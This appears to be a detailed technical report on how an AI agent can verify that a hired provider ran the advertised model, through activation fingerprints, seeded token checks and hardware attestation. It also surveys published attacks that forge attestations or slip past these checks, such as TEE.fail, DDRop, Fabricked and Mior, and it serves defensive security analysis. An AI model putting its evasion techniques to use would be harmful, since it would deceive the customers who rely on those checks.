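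The verifier then decides whether the values are close enough. Computers store such numbers as a power of two (the exponent) multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 (the mantissa). TOPLOC counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and, where they agree, measures how far apart the mantissas are. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 90 exponents differ, or if the mean or median mantissa difference is too large.

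Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and added the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the test of model swaps. Each model generated 2,048 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. TOPLOC accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from a wrong one. It also rejected every reply when the provider had secretly added instructions to the prompt, such as to advertise a vitamin supplement or praise tacos. It raised no false alarms when the provider used an A100 and the verifier used a consumer RTX 4090, or the reverse.

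These results are less conclusive than they look. The researchers chose the thresholds after studying the errors in their own experiments, which partly explains the lack of false alarms. The limit on exponents is also loose. It allows 90 to differ, but at most 28 differed between honest runs in the comparison of attention kernels. The precision test compared 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic, whereas a provider that wants to save money would go from 16 bits to 8 or 4. In preliminary tests, the errors from 8-bit arithmetic were so close to honest rounding errors that the researchers think reliable detection may require matching hardware and software.

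Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses quantization, but that a classifier trained on the same fingerprints detects 4-bit weights within a few tokens. They also propose a smaller fingerprint, in which the provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix. The matrix condenses thousands of activations into as few as two numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. This method sends 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for equal accuracy. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it distinguished 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly after four tokens, at a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. Detecting an 8-bit attention cache (the stored results for earlier tokens) took about 16 tokens.

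VeriLLM also compares activations, but divides the model's layers among several verifiers. Each verifier takes the recorded inputs to its layers and recomputes the outputs. The published tests cover one model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one comparison between an RTX 5090 and an Apple M4 with an honest provider, 1,240 of 3,584 activations were identical and nearly all the others were close. When the provider used a quantized version of the model, only 29 were identical.

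At its chosen thresholds, VeriLLM detected 99.85 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.9 percent of honest runs. Lowering the limit on differing exponents from 5 to 2 percent would raise detection to 99.97 percent and false alarms to 5.2 percent. If the 1.9 percent applied to each answer separately, an honest provider would fail on nine or ten of the 500 answers in the example. False alarms matter even more when cheating is rare, because they make up a larger share of all alarms. If providers cheated on one result in 100, about two-thirds of alarms would be false.

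A more serious weakness of activation fingerprints is that they show the provider ran the text through the right model, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate a reply with a cheap model, run the prompt and reply through the advertised model once, and send a genuine fingerprint. In the example, it could write 500 passing answers itself and fingerprint them the same way.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that this evasion doesn't save money, because the provider still has to run the correct model. The provider does need enough memory for that model, but it can use the same fast single pass as the verifier and avoid the slower work of generating tokens. Lowering the cost of the check therefore also lowers the cost of the evasion. A provider that wants to change the agent's decision wouldn't care about the cost. To catch the evasion, the verifier has to check how the provider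 chose each token.

### Comparing token choices

In the sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues study, the server adds a random number to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature setting controls how large the random numbers are. If the agent supplies the seed for these numbers, the verifier can reproduce them exactly, so almost every position in the output has only one correct token.

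Suppose the verifier's totals are 4.7 for "Queens", 4.6 for "New" and 1.1 for "Boston". The gap is zero if the provider chose "Queens", 0.1 if it chose "New" and 3.6 if it chose "Boston". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.1, but a gap of 3.6 is much harder to explain. Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues built on this idea, limits extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

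The method needs no fingerprints, and the widely used serving program vLLM already accepts a seed with each request. But the provider and the verifier must use the same sampling procedure. The researchers have not tested the method with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used different GPUs and divided the models among GPUs in different ways. In the faulty runs, the researchers quantized the weights or the attention cache, used the wrong seed, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or made the server pick 1 percent of tokens at random from the model's top choices. They did not test a swap to a smaller model or a changed prompt.

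The table shows how well the average gap separated faulty runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, from honest ones. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than guessing. The values cover only thresholds that keep false alarms below 1 percent.

| Change by the provider | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
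| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The check needs so many tokens because a slightly altered model usually produces the same tokens as the original. With minor changes to the setup, more than 95 percent of tokens still matched. An agent could detect 4-bit weights from one long reply, but it would need to pool several replies to detect an 8-bit attention cache.

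The temperature change went undetected because honest runs on different GPUs varied too much. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. An agent that rents machines can often choose a matching GPU type, but one that uses a hosted service may not know which GPU the provider uses.

The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept from an honest provider. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face software library produced gaps about as large as those from an 8-bit attention cache, although it ran the right model at full precision. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main set of honest runs. An honest provider using this library might fail the check, so the agent should specify the acceptable software before the job starts.

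### Providers that adapt to the check

All these methods require the model's weights and the exact prompt. They suit the agent in the example, which has both because it is testing a public model with its own prompts. They don't work for a closed model unless its owner does the checking. If the agent hired a verifier, the verifier would have to see the prompts.

Most of the tests also involve a provider that makes one change and does nothing to hide it. High detection rates in these tests are weak evidence that the checks would catch a provider that knows the check and designs its answers to pass. Karvonen and colleagues tested one simple adaptive attack, aimed at detectors that measure how surprising the provider's tokens are, on average, to the right model. Quantization increases this average, but a provider can bring it back down by lowering the temperature. When the attack was tested with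 Llama 3.1 8B, such a detector did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked because it compared each token with the one the seed required.

A provider could also behave honestly only when it expects a check. Greedy decoding is easy to check because it needs no shared seed, but a provider could run the right model for greedy requests and a cheaper model for everything else. The agent should therefore run its checks with the same settings it uses for real work.

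A provider that changes a single token is much harder to catch. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, the gaps in honest runs had a standard deviation of 0.25. If the tokens are independent, the average over 1,000 tokens would vary by about 0.008 between honest batches. Replacing one token with another that has a gap of 5 would add only 0.005 to the average, which is less than that variation.

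The agent can check for large gaps on individual tokens as well as the average gap. With different GPUs this doesn't help much, because about one token in 1,000 from an honest provider had a gap above 4. With an H200 on both sides, only about one in 10,000 had a gap above 0.9. These figures leave out tokens that the verifier's sampling settings exclude. If the agent checked only the 500 tokens that state the final answers, an honest provider with matching hardware would produce a gap above 0.9 in about one evaluation in 20.

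But a provider could change a token earlier in the reasoning, instead of the final answer, and let the real model continue from there to the answer it wants. It could also change only near ties, where rounding might have led a machine running the model correctly to either token. If 1 percent of tokens are near ties, a 1,000-token reply contains about ten of them. With two options at each, the provider has about 1,000 replies to choose from, and it can return one that leads to a pass. Each gap would be small, though choosing the less likely token too often would raise the average. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this attack, so their detection rates don't show how often it would succeed.

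Customers can abuse tolerant checks too. Ong and colleagues warn that someone could search for prompts that make rounding errors unusually large, so that an honest provider fails the check. If the provider has locked up a deposit, it could lose the money without having cheated.

Exact re-runs avoid both problems if the software is deterministic, because each near tie then has one correct outcome that an honest provider can reproduce. An agent that rents its own machines and faces a high-stakes decision should therefore accept the slower kernels and ask for identical output on a specified GPU model.

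## How trusted hardware vouches for a computation, and what it costs

On trusted hardware, a provider can run the ordinary version of a model just once. The agent relies on a signed report about the software the processor loaded, rather than on a proof or a comparison with a second run. This approach also works for jobs that are hard to prove or repeat exactly, such as a test suite or a simulation with random steps, and for models with secret weights.

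### The isolated area

Early trusted hardware, such as Intel's SGX, isolated part of a single program, so developers had to split their software to use it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so existing software can run unchanged. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's software never receives, and detects attempts to change that memory from outside.

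Language models also need a GPU. Starting with the H100, NVIDIA's data-center cards have a confidential mode that closes most of the GPU to the rest of the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) tested this by reading about four million control addresses on an H100 from outside the virtual machine. In normal mode, 8 percent of the addresses returned a value, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 addresses) in confidential mode. The researchers could not find out what those 1,042 addresses control, because NVIDIA doesn't document them.

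### An attested job, step by step

In the model-switching example, the agent prepares a disk image with an operating system, a serving program and the evaluation script. It then computes the hash, called the measurement, that the processor should report for this image. The provider starts a virtual machine from the image, and the processor takes the measurement before the image's software runs. If the provider has added a back door, the measurement differs from the one the agent computed.

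Next, the agent sends a random number it has never used before. Without this number, the provider could start the right image once, save the report, and send it again later while running something else. The software in the virtual machine generates a new pair of keys and has the processor include the random number and a hash of the public key in its report.

With Intel TDX, the processor adds to the report a code that only it can compute. The provider's software passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small isolated program on the same machine. The enclave checks the code to detect any changes made along the way, then signs the report with a key that traces back to Intel. With AMD SEV-SNP, a security processor inside the chip takes the measurement, and the signing key traces back to AMD.

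The agent checks the signature, checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the certificates behind it, and compares the measurement and the random number with the values it expects. It should also check the firmware version, since old versions may have known flaws. If any check fails, it stops without sending any prompts. Otherwise it encrypts the 500 prompts for the key in the report and accepts only answers signed with that key.

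The encryption also removes some ways to cheat. A provider that can't read the prompts can't recognize a well-known benchmark and treat it differently. It also can't see whether the model passed, so it can't repeat the evaluation until it gets the verdict it wants. The provider can still switch the machine off, so trusted hardware doesn't guarantee that an answer will arrive.

### How the CPU's report anchors the GPU's

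NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU during manufacturing. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. Five certificates link that key to NVIDIA. According to Gu and colleagues, the checking software in the virtual machine replaces the last, the root certificate, with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The software then checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates and compares up to 64 measurements in the GPU's report with the values NVIDIA expects.

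A GPU report alone shows that a genuine card is in confidential mode, but not which program is giving it work. Intel (2026) therefore warns that checking only the GPU doesn't give complete protection. The agent also needs the CPU's report, which covers the software that checks the GPU. If the agent knows that this software rejects unverified cards, a provider can't secretly attach an ordinary one.

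The driver and the GPU also agree on secret keys when they start. All data between the virtual machine and the GPU goes through memory that the provider can read, so both sides encrypt or sign data before putting it there. A counter that changes with each encrypted message prevents the provider from resending an old message.

Intel's checking service can combine both reports into one signed result. Its sample result for two Blackwell GPUs includes the agent's random number, the firmware and driver versions, the status of each certificate, and an overall pass or fail. It also shows that debugging, which can expose a running program, is disabled.

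In *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), 100 attestations of a TDX virtual machine with an H200 took an average of 1.16 seconds each. A remote agent would wait longer, because the checking service in this test ran on the same computer, with Intel's certificates already stored there. The researchers also had to skip the check of Intel's signature because their processor was a pre-production model.

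### What the signature covers

The measurement covers only what the processor loaded at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this limit in the company's own system, where customers' programs start after the virtual machine does, so two different programs on the same machine have identical attestations. Similarly, if the virtual machine used by the agent in the example downloaded the model's weights after starting, the measurement would be the same whichever weights arrived. To prevent this, the agent can put the correct hash of the weights in the image, along with a program that loads only weights that match it.

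Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, point out that an attacker can exploit a bug in a program inside the isolated area just as well as outside it. Many companies also manage their servers with Kubernetes, which lets an administrator run commands inside a virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues warn that an administrator can use this to take full control of a confidential virtual machine without exploiting a bug. The processor would still report the expected measurement, because the machine launched with the software the agent specified. An agent should therefore remove remote login and remote commands from its image.

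Attestation doesn't make up for badly chosen prompts, and if a faulty chip miscalculates, the program may still sign the wrong answer.

### Tying the result to the program

A provider could use one attested machine running the right image to answer the attestation request, and a cheaper machine to process the prompts. Every signature in the attestation report would still be valid. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that the agent must also link the attested software to the endpoint that receives its data. The public key in the report provides this link, but only if the agent checks that its connection uses the same key.

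The program can ask for a second report that includes a hash of the result, instead of relying on a key. *A402* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' payments to the services they buy, writes this as Attest(m), where the processor binds any message m to the measurement of the software that supplied it. The message can be a key, an answer or a longer statement about the job.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the message to attest claims about models (property attestation). Its program records which operation it performed, the agent's challenge, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. For an evaluation, it hashes the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test set and the final score, and adds the GPU's report. The measurement of the virtual machine covers the evaluation code. In the example, the agent could hash its own copies of the weights and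 prompts and compare the results with the recorded hashes to confirm that the score came from those weights and prompts.

Someone other than the agent, such as the model's developer, can order the evaluation and publish an attested score. Any number of agents could then check the signature without repeating the test or seeing secret weights. Attestations can also form a chain, where one might establish that a developer fine-tuned a model on a certain data set, and another that the resulting model wrote a certain reply.

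Large data sets make this harder because they stay on the provider's disk and the program reads records in random order. The provider could change a record between two reads. The program therefore hashes each record with its position as it reads, and multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime, so the order of the reads doesn't affect the result. With a toy prime of 11 and record hashes of 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. If the provider changes the second record and its hash becomes 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime.

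With Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, the MMLU test took 7.93 minutes with property attestation and 7.73 without. Reading the test set from disk with the method above increased the time from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes. Attestation adds proportionally much more time to a very short job. One small inference job took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the program had to hash 15 gigabytes of weights. At the same rate, hashing the 64 gigabytes in the example would take about two minutes, but the agent needs to do it only once for all 500 prompts.

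Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. It confirmed that, in that model, a provider cannot forge or replay an attestation. The model assumes that the processor and its link to the GPU are secure.

### How much slower the model runs

These timings compare runs inside TDX virtual machines, so they leave out the overhead of confidential mode itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured that overhead in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using a server with eight B200s and turning the protection on and off while keeping the hardware and disks the same. Their company sells confidential computing, so it has an interest in reporting low overhead, but some of the figures they reported were high.

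| Model | GPUs | Serving software | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard | 16 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard | 64 | 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion parameters | 1 | Standard | 16 | 2.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion parameters | 1 | Standard | 64 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Modified | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 4 | Modified | 32 | 1.5% |
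| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 8 | Modified | 32 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 8 | Modified | 64 | 5.4% |

The smallest model lost the most, mainly because of how tokens are copied rather than because of its size. Serving software normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the encrypted copy to finish. Nemotron's design prevents this overlap in any mode, so it lost little. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker so the GPU could continue, and the loss on a single GPU almost disappeared. The largest loss with the modified software was 6.5 percent, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 1,024.

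Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer to send, because the CPU has to use an encrypted channel. When Qwen3.5-9B ran in vLLM with eight requests at once, each generation step needed about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. The extra time per step is fixed, so it matters less with larger batches, whose steps take longer. The software can also record a series of commands in advance and send them as one, which reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent in a synthetic test. The arithmetic on the GPU was hardly affected.

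When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs must also encrypt what they send each other, which slows direct transfers by 11 to 18 percent. No software change removes this slowdown, but using fewer GPUs reduces it. MiniMax's slowdown was half as large on four GPUs as on eight, and four GPUs delivered 94 percent of the throughput of eight.

Most of the traffic between GPUs that slows the model comes from reading the prompt, so the slowdown is proportionally larger for short replies. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, MiniMax lost 14 percent of its speed for 256-token replies but only about 3 percent for 2,048-token replies. An evaluation with one-word answers would be near the high end of that range. Training exchanges even more data between GPUs, and each training step took 11 to 24 percent longer.

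Measurements on older GPUs are less favorable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took about 21 percent longer with Mistral-7B and 27 to 30 percent longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B. On an H200, Schambach and colleagues measured 35 to 74 percent more time between tokens, and the increase was larger at small batch sizes. They used standard serving software, so the changes that helped on the B200 might also help on the H200, but they did not test this.

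For the agent in the example, even a large slowdown costs little. SGLang took 1.1 seconds per text in Solberg's test, so one GPU would need about nine minutes for the 500 prompts. Losing 39 percent of the throughput would extend this to 15 minutes, and the delay would cost about $20. Sable's proofs would cost $240 in rent and delay, even when spread over 25 GPUs. The comparison leaves out the time to start a confidential virtual machine, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. Loading the weights is also slower, but 64 gigabytes would take 6 to 18 seconds at the speeds they report.

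### Which machines offer it, and who supplies the expected values

An agent that needs an attested GPU has far fewer machines to choose from, since gaming cards lack the feature. Microsoft rents out virtual machines that combine SEV-SNP with one H100. The card has 94 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model in the example but not for one with 400 billion parameters, even at 4 bits per weight. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists H100s with Intel TDX and, as a preview, the RTX PRO 6000 with AMD SEV. The agent should check which version of SEV it would get, because researchers have broken the integrity protection of generations before SEV-SNP. Google's confidential GPU machines can't be clustered.

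In October 2026, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to dedicated physical servers at outside cloud companies. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), the option is meant for developers of leading AI models who want to protect their models and data on other companies' hardware.

A measurement is useful only if the agent knows the expected value. NVIDIA publishes signed expected values for its drivers and GPU firmware, and runs a service that checks GPU reports. Intel offers a local checker, but it still gets the expected values and revocation status from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's standard combined check returns an error instead of a result. The agent should then wait or use another method, because treating a missing report as a pass would let a provider skip attestation by blocking the connection.

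NVIDIA can't supply the expected measurement for the agent's own disk image. An agent that built the image can calculate it. If someone else built the image, as with a hosted model service, the agent must connect the measurement to source code that it or an auditor can read. This requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often include the time of compilation or store files in a varying order, and either changes the measurement. Without a reproducible build, the agent can confirm that the service runs the version its operator published, but not what that version does.

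The agent may also need to know where the machine is, because it has to trust whoever has physical access to the hardware. That is easier with a large cloud company's data center than with a stranger's server on a marketplace. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't establish the machine's location.

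## Published attacks on trusted hardware and on proof systems

An attack study shows that a guarantee can fail when an attacker has the kind of access the study describes. It doesn't show how often anyone uses the attack, because researchers usually test attacks on machines they control.

When an agent reads such a study, the most important detail is what access the attack requires. A provider owns the machine, chooses its firmware (the software that starts the hardware) and runs the hypervisor (the program that manages the virtual machines). It therefore already has administrator rights and can open the server's case for a few minutes, so an attack that requires both is less far-fetched for a provider than for an outsider.

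### TEE.fail: reading the wires to the memory

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) describes an attack that uses an interposer, a small board between the processor and a memory module. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

Only encrypted data passes through the interposer, but current server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an observer can tell when a value recurs. If an address only ever holds "yes" or "no", an observer who has seen the encrypted form of each can tell which one is stored there. The researchers used such repetitions to recover a key that authenticates an Intel machine's attestations. The machine had every available update, and Intel's own checks rated it fully trusted.

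With this key, an attacker can sign an attestation for any software on any computer, including one without trusted hardware. In the model-switching example, the provider could send a report with the measurement the agent expects, receive the 500 prompts, and make up the answers without failing any signature check.

The attack also defeats GPU attestation, because the agent relies on the CPU's report to know which machine a GPU belongs to. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, that passed NVIDIA's attestation without any hardware protection.

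TEE.fail only reads memory, but that is enough to break attestation, which depends on a secret key. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine, even though the chip had ciphertext hiding. This feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it can't stop someone from reading the signals on the wires between the processor and memory.

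One dishonest hardware owner can sometimes compromise a whole network. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on private data, gave all its validators the same master key and kept it inside trusted hardware. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking a single node. *Secret Labs response to TEE.fail DDR5 vulnerability* says that neither data nor funds were at risk, because the network already had defenses against WireTap, an earlier attack of the same type.

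### DDRop: old data that still looks valid

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that interferes with memory instead of only monitoring it. The parts cost $159 per system when bought for ten systems, excluding development and assembly. An attacker needs one brief visit to install the interposer and, if they control the hypervisor and firmware, can do everything else in software.

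The interposer board drops selected writes. Suppose a program replaces the number 440 at some address with 450. If the board drops that write, the processor later reads 440, which still decrypts correctly. The processor can confirm that the data is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version, a property cryptographers call freshness.

On Intel TDX, trusted firmware keeps tables that specify which memory each virtual machine may use, and it clears each new table before use. The researchers dropped the writes that clear a table, so their own entries stayed in it. Those entries gave a virtual machine they controlled access to the record of its own launch measurement. They replaced the measurement with that of a legitimate program, and the processor put the false value into a valid attestation report.

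They also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which let them copy its memory. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks that prevents this attack, but it does not prevent the forged measurement, because there the attacker alters a record that belongs to its own virtual machine. The forged measurement is the more important problem for an agent that wants to know which program ran.

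According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to work with old laboratory equipment, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. The slowdown might have revealed the attacker. De Meulemeester and colleagues have also published the board designs and firmware, so other attackers don't have to repeat the engineering.

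### Fabricked and Mior: forging AMD reports in software

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows how to forge AMD attestations without touching the hardware. When a server with SEV-SNP starts, AMD's security processor fills in a table that records the owner of each memory page and which accesses to allow. The server's firmware, which AMD explicitly does not trust, sets some of the routes that data takes across the chip. The researchers modified this firmware to send the security processor's writes to the wrong place, so the table stayed unprotected even though the security processor reported a normal start.

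The Fabricked attack on AMD's Infinity Fabric let the hypervisor read and change the memory of any confidential virtual machine, turn on debugging, and give a malicious program the measurement of a trusted one. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a success rate of 100 percent.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. The score is modest partly because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that require administrator rights. That makes little sense for SEV-SNP, which exists to protect customers from the administrator. AMD also scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues showed that they could read the victim's memory. An agent shouldn't use such scores to decide which flaws to ignore.

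The researchers told AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December, and the attack became public in April 2026. An attestation report includes the firmware version, and AMD lists the lowest safe version for each processor series, so the agent can reject machines without the fix. It should apply the same rule to old results. A developer's attested test score from October 2025 may have a valid signature, but the provider could have forged the measurement.

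A second attack from ETH Zurich, *Mior*, became public in November 2026. It also corrupts the start-up process but exploits a separate flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the security processor apparently checks its writes by reading them back. The researchers redirected the writes to a graphics card, which could return the expected values. All 1,000 of their test attempts to read and write a protected machine's memory worked. In a separate test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one.

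*Mior* (2026) classes the attack as software-only, although it requires a server with a suitable device, which a machine rented out for GPU work already has. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026, but it planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December. Each server maker then has to pass the update on, and each owner has to install it.

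Several related attacks have appeared since 2025. *RMPocalypse* corrupted the same table with a single 8-byte write. *BreakFAST* and *Staleus* abuse other parts of the chip's internal routing. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) had already used the Tamarin program to mathematically examine nearly a hundred properties of the software interface, and found several attacks. The routing between parts of the chip lies below that interface, so analyzing the interface alone would not find these later flaws.

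### Connections that end at the wrong machine

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with the encryption used for ordinary web connections. In a diversion attack, a client such as an AI agent checks a legitimate server's attestation but encrypts its data for a compromised server.

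The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on a replacement.

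The agent can limit the harm by asking for a second attestation that contains a hash of the prompts and answers, as in Chantasantitam and colleagues' property attestation. A compromised machine without a working attestation of its own could not produce this second attestation for invented answers. However, the second attestation cannot keep the prompts secret, because the agent has already sent them.

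### Attacks that only reveal secrets

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) reconstructed users' prompts protected by Intel TDX without decrypting any memory. Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can observe which parts of the table the tokenizer accesses and infer the words. The lookups happen on the CPU, so protecting the GPU doesn't prevent the attack. All three Intel server processors tested were vulnerable.

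TDXRay can't change an answer or forge a report, but it lets the provider tell a well-known benchmark from real work, a difference that encryption would otherwise hide. Hornetz and colleagues propose a tokenizer that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the text, and report that its overhead was acceptable for Llama 3.2.

Skyfall, an attack published together with Mior, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. The researchers made this easier by changing the victim's software to pause at the right moment, but The Hacker News reports that a real attacker could use another technique instead. If the same method exposed the key that signs the agent's results, the provider could sign false ones, which would be worse than stealing a prompt.

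The attacks that bear most directly on a false result compare as follows.

| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee lost | Equipment | Affected products | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Memory wires and operating system | Secrecy of keys, including Intel's attestation key | Under $1,000 | 4th and 5th generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |
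| DDRop | One brief visit, then hypervisor and firmware | Fresh memory; true launch measurement on TDX | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Researchers informed both makers before publication |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and firmware | Memory protection; true AMD measurement | None | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Firmware fixes from November 2025 |
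| Mior | Hypervisor, firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Memory protection; true AMD measurement | A graphics card | AMD EPYC 9135 in tests; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly | Platform update planned for December 2026 |
| Attested-TLS flaw | A way to divert the connection to a compromised machine | Link between the attested machine and the connection | None | Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast | IETF work on a verified standard |

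### What the makers promise, and to whom

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. According to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, Intel said after WireTap that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities." DDRop exploits this lack of protection.

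Intel dropped protection against replayed data so that its trusted hardware could encrypt more memory. Its older trusted hardware for PCs had this protection, but Chuang and colleagues note that it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Servers needed up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Intel told the researchers that a software update can't change the encryption in existing processors, so machines already in service will remain vulnerable.

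This position is reasonable for a company that rents from a large cloud provider, which has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. It is a poor fit for a marketplace of machines owned by strangers. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks accept any node with a valid attestation, wherever it is. Their customers use trusted hardware to avoid trusting the machine's owner, but the hardware makers assume that customers trust the owner with physical access to it. In an article reproduced by Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), the security researcher HD Moore says that customers can hardly tell what they are buying.

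The problem concerns data-center cards in privately owned servers, because gaming PCs can't offer attested GPUs. An attack costs the owner of such a server little compared with the $50,000 at stake in the example. The owner pays for the equipment once and can then use a forged Intel key to cheat every customer until Intel revokes the key.

### What an agent can do about hardware attacks

Requiring the latest firmware is the easiest defense. It works against flaws such as Fabricked but not against a stolen attestation key, because whoever holds the key can sign a report with any version number in it. Revoking the key would help, but Intel must first learn that it was stolen.

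Checking the machine's location addresses physical attacks more directly. Chuang and colleagues report that several networks are introducing checks that a processor sits in a known data center. A stricter version accepts only individual processors on an approved list. Either way, the agent must trust whoever vouches for the location, and the network loses the cheap machines in private homes and offices. Location checks also do not protect against Fabricked and Mior if the data center's operator cheats.

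The agent could instead run the job on hardware from two makers and compare the answers. This helps against flaws in one company's design. *Staleus*, for example, does not apply to Intel TDX, because TDX lacks the kind of separate security processor that the attack targets. But TEE.fail and DDRop affect both Intel and AMD processors, which encrypt memory without guaranteeing freshness. The two machines therefore also need different owners, because a single owner could install an interposer on each.

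According to SecurityWeek, one consequence of TEE.fail is that a forged CPU report makes the GPU's report worthless too. An Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU therefore doesn't count as two independent checks, even though different companies made them.

### A false proof that passes every check

Proofs of computation avoid all these problems, because checking them doesn't depend on what hardware the provider used. But they have their own failures, and the most surprising involves the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the provider hashes its own messages to produce the verifier's random numbers.

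In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer. They got the verifier to accept a proof of a false statement, and their method works for any hash function. Earlier attacks that worked for any hash function had broken only protocols that researchers designed to fail.

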